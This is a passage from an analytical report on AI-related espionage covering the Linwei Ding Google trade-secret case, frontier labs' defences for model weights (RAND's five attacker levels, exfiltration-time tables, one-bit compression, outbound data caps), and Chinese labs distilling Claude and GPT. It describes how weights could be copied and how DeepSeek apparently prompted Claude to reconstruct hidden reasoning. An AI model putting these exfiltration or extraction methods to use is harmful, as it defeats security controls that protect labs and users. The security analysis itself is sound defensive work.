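The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and some documents had no confidentiality notice. Some of the information was already public in patents. The defence also said the government was asking jurors to guess what Ding would have done with the files. The jurors convicted him on every count after about three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

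### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdict

Prosecutors charged Ding with thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies dated from the autumn of 2023 or later. At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent in the earlier period from those later dealings, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

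Prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned from the beginning to work with the Chinese state. They also argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same crime, which would put the theft within weeks of the talent application. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen could count as stealing them, a point he had raised at an earlier hearing covered in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. He also said the government had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

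Later that month Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes an order in which he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage.

The acquittal concerns only what prosecutors could prove about Ding's intentions when he took the files. By December 2023 he was seeking support from a state programme, his company planned to sell services to government agencies, and he still had the documents. His lawyer told the court that the prosecution could have fixed its case at trial with a few sentences about the download.

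On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, partly to deter others in Silicon Valley, according to Soha's Vietnamese news report *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The defence wanted three months of home confinement. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort", though his acquittal order less than two weeks earlier had used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

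The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. It faces a demanding standard, since Chhabria found that no reasonable jury could have convicted on this evidence. Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of taking part in or benefiting from the theft, and did not have to prove to a jury that Ding intended to help Beijing. The sanctions may not hurt Zhisuan much, because Ding's lawyers had told the court that the company was defunct. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors, however, described a signed agreement giving one of MiraclePlus's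 affiliates a seven per cent stake. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### Did the Chinese state play a part?

The public evidence supports only an indirect role for China's government. It had said it wanted high-performance computing, and it offered money to people who could bring expertise home. Ding saw a business opportunity in this. In East Germany, by contrast, Carl Zeiss Jena asked for a chip and the Stasi's informants delivered it. An engineer who responds to published policy can bring a state the same kind of material without a spy asking for it, and the state loses no officers if he is caught.

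Ding may have had a more ordinary motive. Engineers sometimes take files to a new employer or a start-up, whatever the country. A founder who cites national policy in a pitch to Chinese investors may only be telling them what they want to hear, so Ding's slides are weak evidence that he was loyal to Beijing.

The case fits the criteria of technology strength, technology gap and ease of entry. But it is weak evidence of how states choose targets because, as far as anyone has shown, Ding himself chose Google's files.

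Prosecutors have struggled to prove a state's involvement in other cases too. In 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against a group of Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. The department had accused the companies of stealing the American chemical company DuPont's secrets for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The number of economic espionage convictions is therefore a poor measure of how much stolen technology reaches foreign governments.

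### The China Initiative and suspicion by ancestry

Ding's lawyers also claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Chhabria rejected this claim in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The claim resembled earlier complaints about the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and related crimes linked to China. Critics said the initiative cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin, and that many of its cases concerned undeclared Chinese jobs or grants rather than stolen secrets.

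In one prominent case, prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of hiding his ties to a Chinese university while he worked on research funded by NASA. A judge acquitted him on all charges, in a ruling reproduced in LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said that grouping the cases under China's name had helped create a harmful perception of bias, though he had not found that prejudice drove them.

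The argument for the initiative was that the threat is concentrated. Most of the incidents Kao and Tadepalli compiled benefited China, and a department with few specialists has reason to assign them where most known cases are. However, such records partly reflect where investigators looked. They also show who benefited from thefts but don't measure how likely a Chinese-born engineer is to commit one.

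A calculation with invented numbers shows why ancestry is a poor basis for screening. Suppose a company has 20,000 engineers, of whom 4,000 were born in China, and ten engineers are stealing files. Suppose eight of the ten were born in China, an assumption that favours screening by origin. Investigating all 4,000 would mean investigating 500 people for every thief found, and it would miss the other two thieves. If an alert for suspicious copying caught nine of the ten thieves and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other engineers, it would flag about 209 people, or 23 for every thief caught.

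Suspicion can also drive away talent. American AI companies employ many researchers born in China, and any who leave because they feel distrusted can legally take their experience to a Chinese competitor.

### Defences aimed at conduct

Google already had many of the usual defences against insiders, but they did not stop Ding during the year in which he took most of the files. The company logged file transfers, limited network access for staff travelling to China, and had an alarm for employees who seemed to be in two places at once. Its employment contract also banned outside work that conflicted with its business.

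One improvement is to let fewer people open sensitive documents. Stricter limits might have kept an engineer who worked on GPU software away from detailed TPU designs, but they also slow down honest engineers, who often learn from other teams' work. Prosecutors said Google restricted these secrets to staff whose jobs related to them, which is hard to reconcile with the defence's figure of 160,000. The convictions do not show that Google's security was good, because the law requires only reasonable measures.

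A company can monitor how much an employee copies or where the copies go. Ding moved 1,255 documents in just under a year, or about 25 a week. An alarm based on quantity might have missed that, since an engineer can easily handle 25 documents in a normal week. A steady flow of files from a work laptop to a personal account is much less common. Someone also has to act on the logs, and Google did not search Ding's history until 19 months after his first upload.

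Checks on outside employment could also have helped. Ding was raising money under his own name, so Google might have found Zhisuan months earlier if it had searched company registers and conference programmes for everyone with access to its most sensitive files. A rule that employees must declare other jobs would be less useful, because mostly honest people comply with it. Searches would do little against North Korean remote workers, who use false identities.

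The simplest improvement would be to suspend an employee's access and search their full history after a first violation. If Google had done this with Ding on 8 December, it would have found the earlier uploads before he downloaded the secrets to his own computer. But copies had already been in his personal cloud account for more than seven months.

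## OpenAI and other frontier labs: phishing, break-ins and the security of model weights

Linwei Ding took documents about the machines that train AI models. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the trained model itself, ready to run. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors. There is little public evidence that states have even tried to break into frontier labs, and the best-known break-in, at OpenAI, may not have involved a state.

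### What is known about attacks on the labs

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board that April. The public learned of the break-in only in July 2024, after two people familiar with it spoke to the New York Times. Fortune (2024) reports that the company did not alert the FBI and that the hacker had no suspected link to a foreign government. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked the judgement about a foreign link at the time.

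The break-in worried Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, who wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

The case shows which of a lab's secrets are easiest to reach, though it reveals little about states. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers. Research ideas are scattered across chat, documents, code and people's heads, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. A forum where engineers discuss their work is a good place to look for them. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password or opening a malicious file, is an easy way in. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could manage phishing, because it depends more on an employee's mistake than on the attacker's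 skill.

Weights have also leaked without any known break-in or espionage. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a language model from Meta that was online by March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

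Google, whose threat intelligence staff track hacking groups around the world, has made the most direct statement about states. In February 2026 it wrote in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" groups, the industry's term for skilled and patient hackers who usually work for a state. It had seen frequent attempts by private companies to copy models using the models' answers.

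Google's statement is useful but narrow evidence. It covers only a few months and only what Google could see. It concerns attacks on models and products, so it may not cover an operation that targeted an engineer's notes or a supplier's network.

### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most operations by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. A theft of weights would be especially easy to miss, because the owner still has the original and the thief can run the copy in secret. The OpenAI break-in, which was much less serious than a theft of weights, stayed out of the news for more than a year even though the company knew about it.

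The lack of public reports that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights is only weak evidence that none has. Suppose someone puts the chance of such a theft at 30 per cent and thinks one in five would have become public by now. Hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 26 per cent. If three in five would have become public, it should fall to about 15 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on how often thefts become public, which outsiders do not know.

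Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, talked to insiders at leading labs for an investigation it coordinated with the State Department. One insider said a lab security official was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own, according to The Washington Times (2024). But a state that had stolen a model would have good reason not to publish its test scores.

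In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 model on several benchmarks. By the official's logic, that would suggest theft, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to its own algorithmic innovations. A Chinese model's quality is therefore poor evidence for or against theft.

Gladstone's own claim needs similar caution. Edouard Harris, its technology chief, told the newspaper that American AI work was "just being stolen on a routine basis", but he gave no example in the article. To protect its sources, Gladstone would not name the labs whose security it criticised.

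### How long it takes to copy a model

The time a thief needs depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

Time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits per second

A model's weights are made up of numbers called parameters. Labs do not usually publish how many parameters their best models have, so the table below assumes one trillion. At two bytes (16 bits) each, these take up two terabytes, which is consistent with RAND's statement that frontier models reach terabytes in size.

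| Storage per parameter | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 1 bit | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

A good office connection runs at a gigabit per second, so an intruder could copy the whole model overnight. At a hundredth of that speed, copying it would take more than a week, giving the security team longer to notice.

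The last row matters because a thief may not need a perfect copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that attackers could probably compress weights to about one bit per parameter. This compression damages the model, but in their scenario the attackers repair it after the theft by training it again. A state with its own AI industry would be better placed to do this.

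Labs can use these figures to their advantage by limiting how much data leaves a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they broke in. Unlike most other defences, this limit doesn't have to anticipate the attacker's method. It works best in hardware, since an intruder who controls the software could remove a software limit. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which gives guidance for defending against the most capable states, therefore recommends physical caps on data leaving the area that holds the weights. These caps work even if nobody detects the theft.

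Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described limits of this kind in May 2025. It hoped eventually to set them low enough that even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. Installing the limits also forced the company to find out where its data was going.

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for what customers receive. Sending text to 100,000 people at ten words a second each, with about six bytes a word, takes 48 megabits per second. If the cap were set at that level, a thief using the whole connection could copy two terabytes in less than four days. But the thief would have to share the connection with customers, and could probably take only a small part of it without being noticed. At one per cent, the copy would take more than a year, or 24 days if the weights were compressed to one bit per parameter.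 The cap therefore works much better with monitoring than alone.

Text also compresses better than weights do, so a lab can lower the cap without cutting customers off. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by keeping the strongest model behind a very strict limit, where it would only answer short questions from a weaker model that writes the full reply. The approach suits text but would not suit services whose outputs are large compared with the model. For those, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for other controls.

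A cap on a data centre's network connection can't stop someone from walking out with a drive, and a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. It also doesn't protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere, such as on a laptop. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

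### What stolen weights are worth

Training costs give a first estimate of what a model's weights are worth. RAND cites reported figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and by the time Bengio and colleagues wrote, leading models generally cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Running a model is much cheaper. For one of GPT-4's generation, RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need to know the model's structure, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

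Running a single copy of a model takes little hardware. Twenty-five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size in AI data centres, would hold a two-terabyte model, with a few more needed for working space. Even a country under sanctions could probably get that many. Its intelligence service could then use the model for hacking or analysis without the maker's safeguards and without the maker seeing the requests. Offering the model to a whole country's businesses would take many thousands of chips, which American export controls make harder for China to get.

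A stolen model also loses value quickly, because comparable models become free to download. Using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines 39 benchmarks, Bengio and colleagues found that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by about a year in 2025. If a state gets a stolen model running three months after release, its advantage over downloadable models lasts nine months if the lag is twelve months, or one month if the lag is four.

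A stolen model could keep its value longer if a spy takes it before its release, or if it has a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, that open models take longer to match. Benchmark averages can hide such a skill. The weights may also help a state attack the original model, which a rival government might be using, since weaknesses are easier to find in a model that one can examine and run freely.

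Research knowledge may be worth more than weights to China in particular. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its benefit "generative", because a better training method improves every model a lab builds afterwards. They report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Such methods would clearly help a Chinese lab that is short of chips. A country without an AI industry could do little with them and would get more from the weights.

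### RAND's five kinds of attacker

RAND sorted attacks into five categories by the people, time and money behind them. It then defined a security level for each category, meaning the protection a system would need to stop that kind of attack.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of the defences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, a second login step |
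| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
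| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network |

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted or isolated from the rest of a machine even while the machine is processing it. Defending against insiders has different requirements from defending against crime syndicates, but RAND grouped the two because the defenses cost about the same.

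RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier labs and government specialists, to help it assess 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It judged eight of these infeasible for attackers at the first three levels but feasible for states. A company could therefore defend itself well against criminals and still be vulnerable to a government using one of these eight methods.

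These ratings are informed opinions, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights (some wanted no more than a few dozen) and about whether limits on outgoing data were worthwhile.

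Level 4 is probably the most relevant to a frontier lab. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year, and a state that wants to catch up in AI could easily put a leading lab among its hundred most important targets. A level 5 operation is harder to justify on economic grounds, because $1 billion would pay for several training runs at the prices RAND cites. A state might still mount one for military reasons, or to keep access through many generations of models. The real cost could also be well below the budget in the table, since large agencies already own many of the tools and use them against multiple targets.

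### Which attackers the labs say they can stop

Anthropic's public commitment is below that level, roughly at RAND's level 3. In May 2025 the company said its new security measures, which it called the ASL-3 Standard, protected weights against non-state attackers, so it could have kept that commitment and still lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service. The measures included limits on outgoing traffic, control over which software could run on employees' machines, and a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions.

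Bengio and colleagues found that some AI developers had committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitment. When The Washington Times asked about Gladstone's findings in 2024, Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. In the statement the newspaper quoted, the company did not name any attacker it expected to stop, which makes the assurance hard to hold it to. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

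Even a precise commitment does not show what a lab does in practice. Gladstone heard that employees worked on laptops in coffee shops and ran experiments on those laptops without proper supervision. Those accounts are more than two years old and came from unnamed insiders, so they may not describe any lab today. A lab that kept weights on laptops, as the FAR.AI speaker described, would fail RAND's level 2 regardless of what it had promised.

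Outside audits would help. Experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh among the field's most important needs. Several of the paper's researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI labs, and they acknowledge that the company could profit from such recommendations, so RAND had independent reviewers check the paper.

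### Should labs try to keep states out?

The main argument for doing so is that a lab cannot undo a theft. It cannot recall a copied file the way it can fix a faulty product, and whoever has the file can remove the safeguards. Preparation also takes a long time. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible, and Bengio and colleagues expect that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would take years. A lab therefore has to start before its models are dangerous enough to need such protection.

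One objection is that a lab pays for its own security while much of the benefit goes to its country, so it will tend to spend less than the country would want. Gekker and colleagues argue that labs face state threats that no company can handle alone, and they suggest public funding for measures that make no commercial sense. Governments can also share secret intelligence about who is attacking. The experts ranked a national policy of deterring theft by states first, ahead of any technical measure. But deterrence would require reliably identifying the attacker, and the OpenAI case shows that a victim may not even tell the authorities.

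Strict security also slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that defending against states will change researchers' daily work, with closed-off facilities, government-style vetting and limits on travel and communication. Many people in the industry argue that the delay would let China catch up. Edouard Harris replies that a lead isn't real if the work is being stolen anyway.

Which of them is right depends on how much research slows and how likely theft is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that security measures slow a lab by 10 per cent, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress a year, and that a successful theft would advance a rival state by six months. The measures then preserve the lead only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points, because 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If a theft would advance the rival by twelve months, a cut of 10 points would be enough.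 This example leaves out any harm the rival might do with the model, but it suggests that someone who thinks theft is rare can reasonably oppose the most disruptive measures, and that Harris, who thinks it is routine, can reasonably support them.

Another objection is that AI research benefits from openness. Researchers can study, test and adapt a model whose weights are public, and smaller countries can build on it for languages that large companies neglect. RAND agrees that there is no point in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. If open models are only a year behind closed ones, securing the closed models' weights delays others from getting similar capabilities by a year at most. That delay could still be useful, for example if a new model is good at finding software flaws and defenders need the time to fix them.

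These objections apply only weakly to the lower levels. The first two levels are mostly good practice that any technology company should follow, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs can reach the third without changing radically. Better tools would ease the conflict at the higher levels. If staff can use a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it, a lab has less reason to restrict how many of them work with it.

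### How the labs compare as targets

The leading labs all score highly on technology strength, so a spy choosing between them would probably look at the other criteria. Google has the widest range of secrets. It trains models, designs AI chips, runs its own data centres and holds personal data on a very large number of people. It also has many employees who might take something, as Ding did. But it has been dealing with state hackers since Operation Aurora in 2009, and its threat intelligence team gives it a better chance than most of noticing them.

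OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer kinds of secrets, but their most valuable ones are their models. Both rent computing power from other companies, so a thief may be able to reach their model weights through a supplier. Foreign states also have reason to want their chat records. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and ChatGPT is the best known of these.

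Meta has published the weights of models such as Llama 4, so nobody needs to steal them. Its unreleased models, research methods and records on the users of its social networks are still worth stealing.

Smaller labs look like easier targets. Harris said their security was "far lower" than that of the biggest companies, so by the expected-gain formula they could be worth spying on even if their secrets are less valuable. But if a small lab's best model is a year behind the frontier, its weights may be no better than those a state can download for free. A spy would have more reason to target such a lab for an unusual training method or a way into a larger partner's network.

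## Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok: copying a model through its answers

A company that cannot get a model's weights can still distil the model by training another one on its answers. Since February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have accused a growing number of Chinese AI companies of doing this to American models on a huge scale. The evidence against some of these companies is fairly strong. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state asked them to do it, so most of this copying may not be state espionage.

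### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing faulty code. Its engineers gather thousands of faulty programs, send each one to a stronger model such as Claude, and save the corrected versions. They throw out the bad answers, which is easy in this case because they can run each program to see whether it works. Then they train their own model on the rest.

Training adjusts the weaker model until it would probably have written the same answers itself. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every token that could come next. For each saved answer, training tries to reduce this quantity:

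Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the weaker model gives to the first token of the answer, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second token given the first, and so on. If training raises one of these probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5, that token's contribution to the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.7. Over many answers, the weaker model learns methods that also work on programs that were not in its training data.

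Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The reasoning is often better training material than the answer because it shows how the model reached it, so American labs hide much of the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

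A strong model can also mark the weaker model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training favours the attempts that score well, so the weaker model can learn from the stronger model's marks without imitating its answers. Simple arithmetic is easy to check, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program still works properly after conversion to another programming language.

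Labs also routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers business customers tools to do something similar.

### What the answers transfer

Distilling a model yields only its answers to the questions the distiller asked, which is less than the whole model a thief gets by stealing the weights. Asia Times reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, acknowledged in April 2026 that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

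The distiller also has to build most of the model. Developers first pre-train a model on a large part of the internet, which takes enormous computing power, and then refine it for particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects the refining stage, and therefore the smaller updates between major releases. Usability matters more for distillation than for weight theft, because a country without an AI industry could run stolen weights but would get little from a collection of Claude's answers.

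Limits on how much data can leave a data centre make weights harder to steal but do almost nothing against distillation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. As plain text, that is very roughly 0.7 to 1.8 terabytes, nearly as much data as the weights of a model with a trillion parameters. Much of it left Anthropic's servers as ordinary replies to customers.

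### What the labs reported

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese companies had got access anyway, through resellers that spread their requests across fraudulent accounts and mixed them with requests from unrelated customers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so volume alone would not have exposed most of the accounts. Anthropic found them through repeated prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

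In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs, and its figures were much larger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the figure for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the new figure for DeepSeek.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | When Anthropic reported them |
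|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12 million, in 14 days of July 2026 | September 2026 |

Anthropic had already told senators in June that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The periods overlap, so adding the two Alibaba figures could count some exchanges twice.

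In the February report, Anthropic said it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. In the Alibaba case, Exame reports that the accounts shared one fixed prompt. This is good evidence that a single organisation ran them, though the prompt alone would not show which one.

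Outsiders cannot check any of this, because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February report to argue for the chip export controls it already supported. But it said that industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

OpenAI's account is more cautious. In July 2026 it found people manipulating its models into revealing their hidden reasoning and linked more than 15,000 users to the activity. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not tell whether one actor was behind everything, but it attributed a core cluster to "individuals associated with Moonshot AI". Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the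 link.

In September, Anthropic alleged that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude, shown or reused its replies, and kept them as training data. Some of these conversations contained sensitive information about multinational companies and people linked to governments. If Anthropic is right, customers who thought they were talking to a Chinese model were sending their questions to an American company.

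### The White House memorandum and the September advisory

The White House took up the labs' complaint on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4. Kratsios wrote in it that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to The Next Web, the memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence about these campaigns with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable. The government also promised to help companies coordinate their defences, but Lawfare's writers were "underwhelmed" by the memorandum's specific actions.

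The government made more specific accusations on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

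The agencies added that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Chinese officials could also have been aware of the campaigns without ordering them, for example by reading about them on Anthropic's website in February. The advisory contains no claim that the state chose the targets, paid for the accounts or received the results.

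The advisory also contains an error about dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but three of the twelve had not been released by then. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that month and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve were available.

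Later versions explain only part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. V3.2 came out late enough to have been trained on answers from all twelve models. But it falls outside the period the agencies gave, and the May version of R1 came out before GPT-5. Perhaps someone combined a list of every model DeepSeek had queried with an older account of how it trained R1. Whatever the cause, the list is poor evidence about R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

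The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, which is odd because OpenAI gives away that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone build on them. These entries suggest that the agencies did not check the details of their advisory carefully. The entries do not undermine Anthropic's findings, which come from its own records.

Their broadest claim, which they infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. But the number of requests cannot show how much of a model's ability came from the answers. That also depends on what other data the company had and how well its own methods worked.

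The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Buying that data would have cost little, though. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the examples used to fine-tune R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the price Exame gives for Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, all of them would have cost $320,000. DeepSeek would have saved far more on the research needed to produce answers of that quality, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

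### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

CNAS thinks the effect is large, mainly because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and would not put so much effort into distillation if it were not worthwhile. This argument is partly persuasive, but a company might distil to save money on skills it could have developed without distillation. CNAS also quotes a researcher at Fudan University who said Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". In Epoch AI's limited tests of public models, distillation improved scores on particular benchmarks.

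If the tokens in Anthropic's February report were divided equally among the three companies, each share would be 8 to 21 times as large as R1's fine-tuning data. The think tank's claim that each share would exceed that data "by orders of magnitude" is misleading. The actual shares were also far from equal, as DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek collected 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. The February figures therefore suggest that distilling Claude mattered much more to MiniMax than to DeepSeek, though DeepSeek was apparently doing far more of it by July.

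CNAS acknowledges that the effect is hard to measure. A proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled answers, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Test scores are inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, which may be because programming skill is easier to distil or because Chinese companies have concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

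The best evidence so far that distillation helps Chinese developers is that some reportedly slowed down after the labs made it harder. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, two people familiar with Z.AI said in late November 2026 that its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Another source said that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. However, these sources are anonymous, and new American limits on computing power arrived in the same month. Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week.

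Computing power may matter more than distillation. The source on Moonshot expected the time between the company's major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing, but did not predict anything so drastic from the loss of distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its Kimi K3 model's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. Both could have contributed, since a model with a better architecture can also learn more from the same answers.

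### Espionage, breach of contract or normal research

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the companies broke its terms of service, and it has a strong case for breach of contract. CNAS argues that some of the conduct was probably also criminal, because using fraudulent credentials can break American laws on wire fraud and computer misuse.

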